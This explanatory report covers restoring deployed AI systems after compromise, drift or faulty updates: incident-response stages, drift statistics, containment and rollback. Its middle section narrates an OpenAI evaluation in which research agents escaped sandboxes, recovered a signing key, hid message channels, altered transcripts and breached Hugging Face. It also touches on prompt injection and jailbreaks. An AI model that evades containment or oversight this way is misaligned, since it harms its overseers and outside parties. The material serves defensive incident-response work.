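# Recovering deployed AI systems from compromise and drift: rollback, update authority and staged deployment

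## What can go wrong in a deployed AI system and what has to be restored

Recovering a deployed AI system means returning it to acceptable behaviour after someone has tampered with it, its behaviour has drifted, or an update has made it worse. Most of the methods come from computer security, where teams contain an intrusion and rebuild from clean copies, and from software engineering, where teams release a change to a few users first and withdraw it if it fails. Both approaches depend on being able to find the faulty part and having a good copy of it. These conditions are harder to meet in an AI system, because much of its behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote, and because the same request can produce a good answer at one time and a bad one at another.

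The company that trains a model is its provider, and the organisation that runs a system for users is the operator. One company is often both. A bank that builds a customer assistant on a rented model is only an operator, so it controls far less of what it may have to repair.

### The parts of a deployed system

The model is the central part of the system. It consists of weights, the numbers set by training that determine what it computes. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during and after training. A provider that has kept a checkpoint can load it again exactly as it was.

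Several layers of ordinary software and text surround the weights. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, usually invisible to users, that the operator places before every conversation. The serving software receives each request, sends it to a machine, runs the weights there and turns the resulting probabilities into words. One model may need several versions of this software. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the Claude models run on three makes of chip and reach customers through Anthropic's own API and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. The serving layer also includes default settings, such as how long a model reasons before it answers. Safety filters are separate programs, often small models themselves, that inspect requests and answers and block some of them. A team can store and compare versions of the prompts, serving software and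 filters, and can restore an old version of each.

Other parts, including retrieved data and memory, change while the system is in use. Retrieved data are documents that the system looks up, in a company's files or on the web, and adds to a request before the model answers. Memory is what an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps by operating other software) has stored from earlier work. An operator can take snapshots of its own document store and of an agent's memory, but restoring a snapshot removes any true and useful information added since it was taken. The operator can't restore web pages this way because they belong to other people.

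Tools are the programs through which an agent acts, for example by sending an email or paying a bill. The operator can restore an earlier version of its own tool code, but not of the outside service that the tool uses. Restoring the code also doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email. Credentials are the passwords and keys that give access to those services. Restoring a stolen credential doesn't help, because the thief has it too, so the operator has to cancel it and issue a new one.

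### The stages of incident response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, publishes the current American guidance on computer incidents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced NIST's 2012 handbook, which described a cycle of preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review. The handbook suited a time when incidents were rare and most were over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new guidance treats preparation as ongoing work and recommends that teams share lessons as soon as they find them.

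The reorganisation kept the practical stages. Responders first contain the incident so that it doesn't spread, for instance by cutting a machine off from the network. They then remove the cause by deleting malicious software, disabling hijacked accounts and closing the weakness that let the attacker in. Next they restore the system by rebuilding it or loading clean backups. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking the backups for signs of compromise before use, and the restored system before it goes live. Once the recovery meets set criteria, somebody declares it over, and the team writes a report on what happened. The stages can overlap or conflict. A team that watches an intruder for longer learns more about the intrusion, but delays the return to normal service and gives the intruder time to reach other systems.

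Recovery is more complicated when a system includes a trained model. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) describes recovery actions of increasing difficulty. In the simplest cases, the operator restores data from a backup, updates software or replaces credentials. Harder cases require a rollback, which means putting an earlier version of the system, or of one of its parts, back into use. In the hardest cases, the operator has to retrain the model completely. The draft also recommends that organisations keep records that ordinary incident response doesn't need, such as which version of a dataset was used to train a model, with what settings and when.

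The draft gives less guidance on removing the cause. Its column on securing AI systems says only that standard cybersecurity practices apply, both to this stage and to checking a restored system. More specific advice, to deal with poisoned training data and test restored models for what may remain of it, appears only in the column on AI that an organisation uses for its own defence. Yet poisoned data can affect a customer-service model just as easily, and responders cannot remove the resulting fault from the model's weights by deleting a file. The draft may still improve, as NIST held three working sessions on the profile in April and May 2026 and is reviewing public comments, according to *Cyber SI Profile*, its page for the since renamed project.

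Microsoft's guidance for incident responders describes why it is hard to confirm that a model has been repaired. In conventional software, an engineer can repeat the input that caused a fault and check that the fault has gone. A model can respond differently to the same input, so one good answer proves little. Microsoft therefore works in three steps and monitors the system after each: it blocks known bad inputs or restricts access within the first hour, widens those measures over the next 24 hours, and only then changes the model or its filters. It also warns that investigators may never isolate a single defect, because training data, later tuning, retrieved text and the user's request can together produce the behaviour.

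### Compromise, drift and faulty update

Three kinds of problem call for recovery. A compromise is an unauthorised change to any part of an AI system, or unauthorised control over it. Drift is a change over time in a system's behaviour or performance that nobody chose, whether or not the model itself has changed. A faulty update is an authorised change that makes the system behave in ways its operator did not intend.

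A compromise differs from a faulty update in that the change is unauthorised. Both can affect the same part of a system. In May 2025 an unauthorised edit altered the system prompt of the chatbot Grok, and two months later an authorised code change gave Grok bad instructions. Nelson and colleagues use the definition of an incident in a 2014 federal statute, which covers harm to information or systems "without lawful authority" and breaches of law or security policy. An authorised mistake usually meets neither condition, however much damage it does. Faulty updates and drift therefore fall largely outside the guidance, although its later stages suit them well enough.

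Responders need to know whether a failure is a compromise, a faulty update or drift, because that determines what they can trust. After a compromise, they have to suspect the backups and expect the attacker to return. A faulty update has an author and a date, and there is usually a sound version before it. Drift may have no start date, in which case there is no obvious version to restore.

Suppose a provider replaces the model behind an interface without telling anyone, and a customer's assistant changes overnight. Because the provider chose the change, this is a faulty update by another company if the contract allowed it, although it looks like drift to the customer. The customer never held the old weights, so it cannot restore them. It can only ask for the older version by name, if the provider still offers it, or move to another model.

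The reverse case is a model that stays the same while its users change. A tax assistant built for employees starts getting questions from the self-employed, and more of its answers are wrong. This is drift, because performance has fallen without anyone choosing it, but rolling back would not help, since the older version would do just as badly. A stored checkpoint also becomes outdated as the world changes, which is why Megas and colleagues recommend testing stored models regularly.

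A poisoned document in a retrieval store is harder to classify. Suppose an attacker emails a company hidden instructions, and an agent later reads and obeys them. The email arrived by a permitted route, since anyone may write to the company, but it gave the attacker control that was not permitted, so this is a compromise. If an employee had filed an outdated price list in the same store in good faith, it would have been a faulty update. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "behavioral drift" for any departure of an agent from its task, including one that an attacker caused. Its classification still shows that recovery depends on the cause. If the cause was a passing error, the operator can return the agent to an earlier step and let it try again. If the poisoned document is still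 in the mailbox, the agent will read it again and may fail in the same way.

An agent's memory can also change its behaviour. Over months of work it may store notes such as "this client prefers quick approval" and then skip checks it used to make. This is drift if the notes came from ordinary work and compromise if an outsider planted them, but the behaviour can look the same in both cases. An operator can tell them apart only with a record of where each note came from, and without one has to treat the whole memory as suspect.

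### Incidents in which the symptom misled

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, sometimes when users had not prompted it to do so. Musk had announced a few days earlier that an update would make Grok's answers significantly better, and on 9 July he wrote that Grok had been too compliant to its users. An observer could therefore reasonably have blamed the new model or the users.

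In a later statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a change to code upstream of the chatbot. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the change brought a set of abandoned instructions back into use, and they stayed live for 16 hours until xAI disabled the chatbot. The company found the harmful lines through ablations, removing parts of the instructions and comparing the results. These lines included instructions not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post being answered, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Musk had correctly described Grok as compliant, but the cause was these instructions, which together led it to repeat whatever the thread already contained, including hate speech.

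This was a faulty update, and xAI repaired it by removing the old code and restructuring the system around it. Restoring earlier weights would have left the instructions in place. An older configuration would not necessarily have been safe either, because the fault came from old code. The account is xAI's own, and it doesn't rule out the weights as a contributing cause. The three lines of instructions are mild enough that another model might have received them without praising Hitler.

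From early August of the same summer, users complained that Anthropic's Claude was giving worse answers. The company denied that it lowers quality when demand is high, and its engineers eventually found three bugs in the serving software.

The first bug, on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so a user sent to a wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted, while others noticed nothing. The second bug, caused by a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips, occasionally made very unlikely words likely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared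 in English answers.

The third took the longest to understand. A model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the serving software draws from the most likely ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely candidate sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to parts of the calculation that ran at different numerical precision and so produced different top candidates. In late August 2025, they deployed a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second fault in a fast approximate sorting routine. That routine gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The symptoms changed with unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were running.

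Anthropic rolled back the second bug on 2 September. It rolled back the third model by model between 4 and 12 September, including Sonnet 4 as a precaution although nobody could reproduce the fault there. It then switched to an exact sorting routine. This is an example of fixing forward, which means correcting a fault with a new change instead of returning to an earlier version. The end of an incident can be untidy. On 12 September, Anthropic added another model to the list of those affected in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), and ten minutes later wrote that it saw no continuing problems. It closed the incident on 17 September. The rollout of the routing correction to Amazon's cloud was complete by 18 September.

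The company had tested these changes with benchmarks and released them first to small "canary" groups of users. The benchmarks missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Each bug also produced different symptoms at different rates on different machines, so the complaints did not point to any one cause.

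Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a comparable case from spring 2026, again with three overlapping causes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium, because long waits had made the program appear frozen. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April the company added a line to the system prompt to limit the length of answers. Engineers had tested that line for weeks without finding any harm, but when they removed prompt lines one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for two models.

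Anthropic reversed the first change on 7 April, corrected the second on 10 April and withdrew the third on 20 April. The second, a bug, had passed human and automated code review and several layers of testing, and two unrelated internal experiments had made it hard to reproduce. The underlying interface to the models was unaffected throughout, but many users had concluded that Claude itself had declined. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and complaints of "gaslighting", and quoted one user who appreciated the postmortem but did not trust that every issue was over.

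The lowered reasoning effort is a borderline case of a faulty update. Anthropic knew from its own trials that medium effort was faster but gave slightly weaker results, and the change worked as intended. Users rejected the tradeoff, so the change was more a poor decision than a fault, although the remedy was the same.

The companies identified seven harmful changes across the three episodes, and none was a change to the weights. This is evidence against presuming that AI failures can't be traced to a line of code. But the sample is small and partial, since all the accounts come from the companies themselves, and a company can explain a bad setting more easily than a model that went wrong in training. The model was at fault in one well-known case, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The episodes do support the rule that responders should find out which part changed before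 they decide what to restore. They also suggest that companies fix noticeable failures much sooner. Grok's lasted 16 hours, while each of the Claude episodes ran for about six weeks from the first harmful change to the last repair.

### Detecting drift against a fixed baseline

In both Claude episodes, the first complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual ones. Instead of guessing whether a system has got worse, an operator can measure it against a fixed baseline. The operator picks a version it trusts, a fixed set of requests that resembles real use, and a rule for what counts as a failed answer. It runs the trusted version on those requests and stores the answers with their scores. Later it runs the current system on the same requests, applies the same rule, and compares the two failure rates.

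Chance makes the rates differ even when nothing has changed, so the operator needs enough answers to see past it. For two independent samples of equal size, the number of scored answers from each version is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5% significance, so the test will wrongly report a difference between two equally good versions one time in twenty. The value z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, so the test will detect a real difference of the stated size four times in five. To tell a failure rate of 3% from one of 2%, the operator needs 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 3,800, answers from each version.

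The number of scored answers needed to detect a difference between two failure rates grows roughly with the inverse square of that difference. Distinguishing 4% from 2% takes about 1,140 answers per version, and distinguishing 2.5% from 2% takes about 13,800. A fault like the routing error of August 2025 can require far more. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of answers fail anyway and that a misrouted request is ten percentage points more likely to fail. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests then raises the overall failure rate from 2% to 2.08%, and the operator would need about 490,000 scored answers from each version to detect it. Tests that bypass the production routing cannot detect such a fault, however many answers are scored. Anthropic has since committed to running its quality tests continuously on its production systems.

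An operator needs fewer requests if it runs both versions on the same ones, because only the requests on which they disagree help show which version is better. If only the new version fails on 1.2% of requests and only the old one fails on 0.2%, about 1,100 requests are enough to detect the same one-point difference. Frequent testing requires more requests. A team that tests every day at 5% significance can expect a false alarm roughly every three weeks, so it needs a stricter threshold or a second test before it acts.

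The comparison also depends on the grader, the person or program that marks answers as failures. The grader is now often another AI model, which can also change. Suppose a grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly fails 1% of good answers. If the true failure rate is 2%, the measured rate is 2.8%. If an update to the grader doubles its wrongful failures, the measured rate rises to nearly 3.8%, an increase of about one percentage point, even though the system being graded has not changed. A grader that becomes more lenient is worse, because it can hide real damage. Operators can prevent these errors by keeping the grader's version fixed, or by rescoring the stored baseline answers with the new grader so that they compare only scores from the same version.

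A change in the mix of requests similarly misleads an operator who samples live traffic. Suppose programming requests fail 5% of the time and all others 1%. If programming grows from a quarter of the traffic to half, the overall failure rate rises from 2% to 3%, even though the rate for each kind of request is unchanged. The operator can avoid this mistake by using a fixed set of requests or by comparing the rates within each kind. But a fixed set becomes outdated and cannot reveal failures on requests that nobody was making when the operator assembled it, so operators also need to measure live traffic. If the live rate rises while the rate on the fixed set holds steady, the likelier causes are a change in the users or a fault in a part of the system that the test requests do not pass through.

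Agents need a different standard of correctness, since two runs can take different steps and both complete the task. El Hamraoui and colleagues compare a run with a set of acceptable runs, and date the start of drift to the first step from which the run no longer matches any of them. Their method has to be given the suspected starting point, so it cannot serve as a detector. An operator that scores each complete run as a success or a failure can use the same formula as before, though each score takes far more resources.

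### From the cause to the part

| Cause | Kind of trouble | Part to restore | What the operator or provider does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model version behaves badly | Faulty update | Weights | Loads an earlier checkpoint |
| Someone has poisoned the training data or altered the weights | Compromise | Weights, and anything built from them | Loads a checkpoint from before the tampering, or repairs or retrains the model |
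| Harmful instructions reach the model | Faulty update or compromise | System prompt, and the code that assembles it | Removes the lines and checks older versions for them |
| Requests go to the wrong servers, or a setting or compiler corrupts answers | Faulty update | Serving software | Rolls back or fixes forward on every platform |
| A filter lets harm through or blocks good answers | Faulty update or drift | Safety filter | Restores the earlier filter or adjusts the current one |
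| A poisoned document enters the store | Compromise | Retrieved data | Removes the document before the system runs again |
| Stored notes alter an agent's conduct | Drift or compromise | Memory | Removes the suspect notes or loads an earlier snapshot |
| An outside service changes its behaviour | Faulty update by another company | Tool connection | Adapts the connection or changes the service |
| A thief obtains a key | Compromise | Credentials | Cancels the key and issues a new one |
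| A provider silently replaces the model | Faulty update by the provider | Choice of model version | Requests the older version or changes provider |
| The users or their requests change | Drift | No earlier version helps | Adapts the system or limits its use |
| The grader changes | False alarm | Measurement | Scores old and new answers with one grader |

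## Restricting, isolating and shutting down a system

Finding the faulty part of an AI system can take weeks, as it did for Anthropic's engineers in 2025. If the system may be doing harm in the meantime, the operator has to limit what it can do before anyone knows the cause. Containment gives investigators time but doesn't fix the fault, and it reduces service, so most disputes about it concern how much to switch off and how soon.

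### Quarantine, shutdown, deletion and rollback

Quarantine means cutting off a suspect system, or part of one, from users, tools, networks and other systems while keeping it for study. An operator that quarantines an agent might stop new requests, cancel its access to email and disconnect its machine from the network, but leave the machine running so that investigators can examine what the agent was doing. A shutdown stops the system from running. The weights and other stored files survive, but anything held only in working memory is lost. Deletion destroys the stored copies too, so investigators can no longer test whether the model was at fault.

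Rollback restores service but doesn't by itself contain the suspect model. A company can return its customers to last month's model within minutes while the newer, suspect one keeps running in an internal test with the same tools and passwords. The company also has to quarantine the newer model.

### Five kinds of restriction

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is an early framework for containing AI models. It sorts the measures a developer can take into five kinds, which can be combined. It covers models that customers use through an interface the developer controls.

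The mildest restrictions apply only to particular users. A developer can block an account that has misused the model, or remove everyone except an "allowlist" of approved customers. Both require the developer to know who its users are, which is easy with paying customers but hard with people who use another company's application built on the model.

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to deny both models to foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June the government approved a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

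Frequency limits cap the number of requests per hour, or the number of people or applications that may use a model. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a developer raises its hourly limit, which lets users' agents work for long stretches without a break. Some of them run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The developer then restores the old limit for all but a few safety-critical customers. Such a cap slows legitimate heavy users as much as malicious ones, and it does little to prevent harm that requires only one response.

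A developer can also remove capabilities or features, for example by filtering the model's answers, shortening the text it accepts at once, stopping customers from training their own variants, or preventing an agent from setting itself new goals. Microsoft's first-hour block on known bad inputs is one such measure. The effect on users depends on the feature. Shortening the permitted text makes every longer request fail, while tightening a filter blocks some harmless requests. Fable 5 returned with a new filter that stops the reported way around its safeguards in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledges that the filter flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

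Filters can even obstruct the response to an incident. While investigating an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, sent records of the attack to commercial models for analysis. The models' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, which it ran on its own machines.

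Restrictions on use leave the model running but block certain applications. A developer might forbid its use in self-driving cars, cut its web access, or offer a narrower version trained for one task. The developer then has to find out what customers do with the model, and customers in a forbidden field lose the service entirely.

The last kind is shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues include withdrawal from the market, cutting the power to the machines, a ban on return until an independent review, and destruction of the model. They group destruction with the reversible measures, although it removes evidence. A shutdown breaks every application that depends on the model, and in some industries people could die as a result. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses relied on either. O'Brien and colleagues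 expect companies to hesitate more to shut down models as businesses rely on them more.

### What later guidance has added

O'Brien and colleagues modelled their process on NIST's 2012 handbook, now superseded. They recommended that developers set thresholds for each measure in advance, but did not specify what the thresholds should be or which measures should start automatically. Companies and public bodies have since worked on parts of these questions.

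Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks (techniques that get past a model's safeguards) with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others can find the technique. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The scale covers misuse by people, but not drift or agents that exceed their task unprompted.

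OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident described below that its most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the usual practice, in which responders need a reason to stop. OpenAI is also building a mechanism to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and plans to define who may pause activity and who may approve restarting it.

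The training records that NIST's draft profile recommends also help organisations trace copies of a model. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a clearinghouse where agencies share information on software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has committed to taking part and to notifying officials of significant jailbreaks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log misbehaviour by agents systematically and investigate what caused the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

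Most of these procedures are still drafts or one company's own rules. Anthropic acknowledges that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. Developers in 2026 therefore have more procedures than they did in 2023, but still no common threshold for taking a model out of service.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The intrusion at Hugging Face began in a research environment at OpenAI, whose two attempts to contain it are publicly documented in unusual detail. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, so it had switched off the safeguards in customers' versions. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

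Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the company's account of its response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents did, but did not cover OpenAI's investigation or repairs.

The agents ran in sandboxes, closed environments without direct internet access. They shared one internal service that supplied software packages. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to that service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents kept their access for another week, until their own traffic overloaded the service late on 4 July.

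On 5 July responders found the compromise. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By early on 6 July they had a rebuilt version running, with the known flaw blocked. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service, and they soon found a new way to exchange messages. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

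An early restart can undo a recovery, and here it did so within about a day. The rebuild had repaired the service but had not changed the agents. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents could leave one another messages in the service and reach the internet through it. OpenAI later reviewed the training and found that some tasks had rewarded the model for probing its surroundings in ways nobody intended. Repairing the service could not remove behaviour that training had put into the weights. The leaders of the response also didn't know that the message exchange existed or why it mattered.

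A longer pause would have helped only if responders had used it to study how the agents behaved and test the rebuilt service against them, because the agents' next route relied on a flaw that nobody had yet discovered. Responders had some warning, as OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. The company accepts that early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

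The second containment began on 19 July, when agents regained administrator access to the service. Earlier activity had left material in the service's storage that let them recover its signing key, the secret that makes an administrator's credential valid. With that key they could issue themselves new credentials, so revoking old ones would not have kept them out. The material probably dated from 13 July, when other agents had stolen the key, so the first clean-up could not have removed it. The agents on 19 July were in a separate evaluation and ran on a different internal model, so quarantining the research model alone would not have stopped them either.

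Responders began stopping the evaluations that afternoon. In the first hours of 20 July, they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI then blocked the evaluation from running anywhere, temporarily cut off all outbound network access for the research environment's workloads, and removed the package service from that environment.

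Containing the model itself took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found another checkpoint from the family, which had little traffic, and shut it down. It also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their old locations and began changing the keys that protect them.

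OpenAI doesn't explain why there was still training and use to stop on 25 July if every workload had ended two days earlier. The first report may have covered fewer workloads than it seemed to, or work may have restarted. The checkpoint found on 29 July is clearer evidence that the inventory behind the lockdown was incomplete, even though only a small number of OpenAI's own staff used the research model and teams from across the company were working on the problem.

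### Evidence, access and credentials

Responders to such an incident need to preserve evidence, cut access, revoke credentials and trace derivatives. The order matters because each task can interfere with another.

Preserving evidence comes first because the later work destroys it. For an AI system, this evidence includes the exact version of every part, from the weights to the agent's memory, and logs of requests, answers and tool use. A model may not repeat a fault when tested again, so a record made at the time can be the only proof of what it did.

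OpenAI's responders benefited from this on 20 July. Agents had stored stolen material in a stranger's account on an outside platform, where anyone could read it. OpenAI preserved the files before removing them from public view. They included credentials for Hugging Face's systems, which OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after an intrusion into its systems, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. If OpenAI had deleted the files without preserving them, it might have taken longer to learn that its agents were responsible.

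Leaving the files in place for a fuller study would have exposed other people's credentials for longer. Preserving evidence usually conflicts with acting quickly, since copying a large disk can take hours and an intruder or an agent can go on acting throughout. Quarantine eases this conflict because responders disconnect the machine before copying it, and lose little more than the state of its open connections. If harm is already under way, they should cut access even if they lose some evidence.

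Operators lose less evidence in a shutdown if the system has already been sending its logs to a separate store. That store has to be out of the agents' reach, since METR found that agents had altered small parts of some of the transcripts it examined. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and used AI agents to reconstruct the events from it in hours instead of the usual days.

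Responders also need to keep a record of what they remove during clean-up. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk by the company, says that OpenAI deleted the agents' messages during the first recovery. OpenAI's own report mentions only that it preserved the service's storage. Both accounts can be true if responders kept a copy before clearing the live service. In that case, they had the messages but had not understood them before the restart, so keeping the copy gave them little protection.

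Responders should cut off an intruder's access before cancelling credentials, because an intruder who controls the machine that issues credentials can replace any that are cancelled. They should then cancel the exposed keys and any key that can create others. Responders rarely know exactly which keys an intruder has copied. Hugging Face replaced those it knew to be affected and then began a wider replacement as a precaution. Every legitimate program that uses a cancelled key stops working until somebody gives it a new one. Some credentials belong to other organisations, which have to cancel them themselves.

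### Tracing copies and derivatives

A derivative is a model, dataset, memory or agent that was made from a suspect one and may have inherited its fault. Developers make many derivatives, because they train variants of a model for particular tasks, compress it to run on cheaper machines, and use its answers to train other models. Responders start from the suspect checkpoint and trace everything made from it, directly or indirectly. They also have to check the model that the checkpoint was made from, because if that model already had the fault, everything else made from it is suspect too.

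| Copy or derivative | What it may carry over | How responders can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the weights | The whole fault | Compare digital fingerprints of stored files |
| Compressed or converted copy | Most or all of the fault | Conversion records, since the fingerprint has changed |
| Variant with further training | The fault, perhaps weakened or hidden | Training records that name the parent model |
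| Model trained on the suspect's answers | Behaviour visible in those answers, and perhaps more | Records of where each dataset came from |
| Dataset or document store containing its output | False or harmful material | Labels that identify the source of each entry |
| Memory of an agent that used it | Bad notes and instructions | Logs that link each note to a model version |

A search of running systems turns up busy copies first, and a forgotten one with little traffic can escape it. An organisation can estimate how much it has missed by making two inventories in different ways, for instance one from training records and one from a scan of its storage. If the first lists a copies, the second lists b, and m copies appear in both, the estimated total is

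N = a × b / m

Suppose the records list 40 checkpoints, the scan finds 36, and 32 are on both lists. Together the lists contain 44 different checkpoints. The estimated total is 40 × 36 / 32 = 45, so about one is still missing. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. It assumes that a checkpoint missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. A researcher's private copy on an unregistered machine would probably be missing from both, so the estimate is better read as a minimum.

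### Whether to stop a suspect system at once

The case for stopping a system immediately is that it can do harm quickly. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03, and responders began to stop the evaluations at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets held in the company's cloud storage for passwords and keys. Ordinary automation can fail even faster. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software.

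But OpenAI was stopping an experiment, and a halt on 27 June would have delayed some research without harming any customer, so caution was easy to justify. It is harder to justify when people depend on the system. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reported that the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 19 days and affected every customer. Anthropic said the danger was slight because all the older and weaker models it tested, both its own and competitors', could reproduce the single working attack that had caused the alarm. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but the case still illustrates that a shutdown can disrupt many customers even when the danger that prompted it is minor.

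A simple comparison separates the two positions. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, H the harm per hour if it is real and the system keeps running, and C the harm per hour of an outage. Stopping during the investigation is the better choice when

p × H > C

If a real compromise would cost £1 million an hour and an outage £10,000, the operator should stop the system as soon as it thinks the alarm is more than 1% likely to be real. People who oppose an immediate stop usually believe that an outage would do a lot of harm, as it may in a hospital, while those who favour one usually believe that a compromise would do very large or permanent damage. Much of the disagreement arises because nobody can estimate the harm from a new kind of failure well.

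A prepared fallback, such as an older model, conventional software or human staff ready to take over the essential work, lowers C. If it reduces the cost of an outage from £10,000 to £1,000 an hour, the operator can justify stopping the system at a probability of 0.1%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to require fallbacks in their contracts, above all for critical functions. During the June 2026 suspension, Anthropic's other models remained available, as Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended* notes, so many customers had an alternative.

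The measures that limit disruption during a shutdown have weaknesses. An older model from the same family may have the same fault. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company shuts down a model that has been secretly taking computing power from other users, and refuses to restore its predecessors until it has checked them for the same behaviour. Customers may also neglect their fallbacks, even if their contracts require them to maintain them. Keeping the suspect model available to a few essential users is also risky because an attacker could break into their accounts. For a few uses, such as deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, O'Brien and colleagues think it may be safer to limit the role of AI from the start than to rely on a fallback.

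### Open weights

Developers who publish a model's weights cannot quarantine the model afterwards. Every restriction described here depends on requests passing through a system that the developer controls, and requests to a downloaded copy do not. The developer can delete the original files, publish a corrected version and warn users, but it cannot make anyone replace the old copy. People may have trained variants of it, passed it on or moved it to machines with no internet connection. Stolen weights are out of the developer's control for the same reason. O'Brien and colleagues therefore excluded open models from their framework and advised developers to keep control over access.

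Operators and cloud companies still have some control over open models. An operator can quarantine its own copy without anyone's permission. Cloud companies can act on a larger scale, because anyone serving many users needs a lot of computing power and usually rents it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud companies verify the identity of their largest customers, help trace who is running a harmful model, and shut it down on a lawful request. These measures don't work against someone who runs a model on their own hardware.

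Running a model independently of its provider prevents a recall, but it can also help in an emergency. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 to analyse an intrusion into its systems because no provider could block its requests or receive the stolen credentials they contained. It now advises other defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and vetting a model they can run themselves.

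## Rolling back to an earlier version of the model

After containing a faulty model, responders can often restore full service fastest by bringing back the version that ran before the trouble began. Engineers routinely roll back ordinary software, but rolling back a trained model takes more preparation because its behaviour depends on the prompts and programs around it. Responders also need to choose the version more carefully, because the previous one may have had a milder form of the same fault.

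### How a rollback works

A rollback depends on what the provider saved before anything went wrong. At each release, the provider stores the weights with the system prompt, filters, serving software and settings that ran with them, and treats them all as one version. It also records a fingerprint of every file, a short code that is calculated from the file's contents and changes if anyone alters them. The fingerprints belong somewhere that people who can change the files cannot access. The provider also keeps the test results from the release as evidence of how that version behaved.

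When a fault appears, responders look for the last known-good version, which is the latest one with evidence that the fault was absent. They load it on machines that serve no users, check its fingerprints and run tests, including the requests that produced the fault in the current version.

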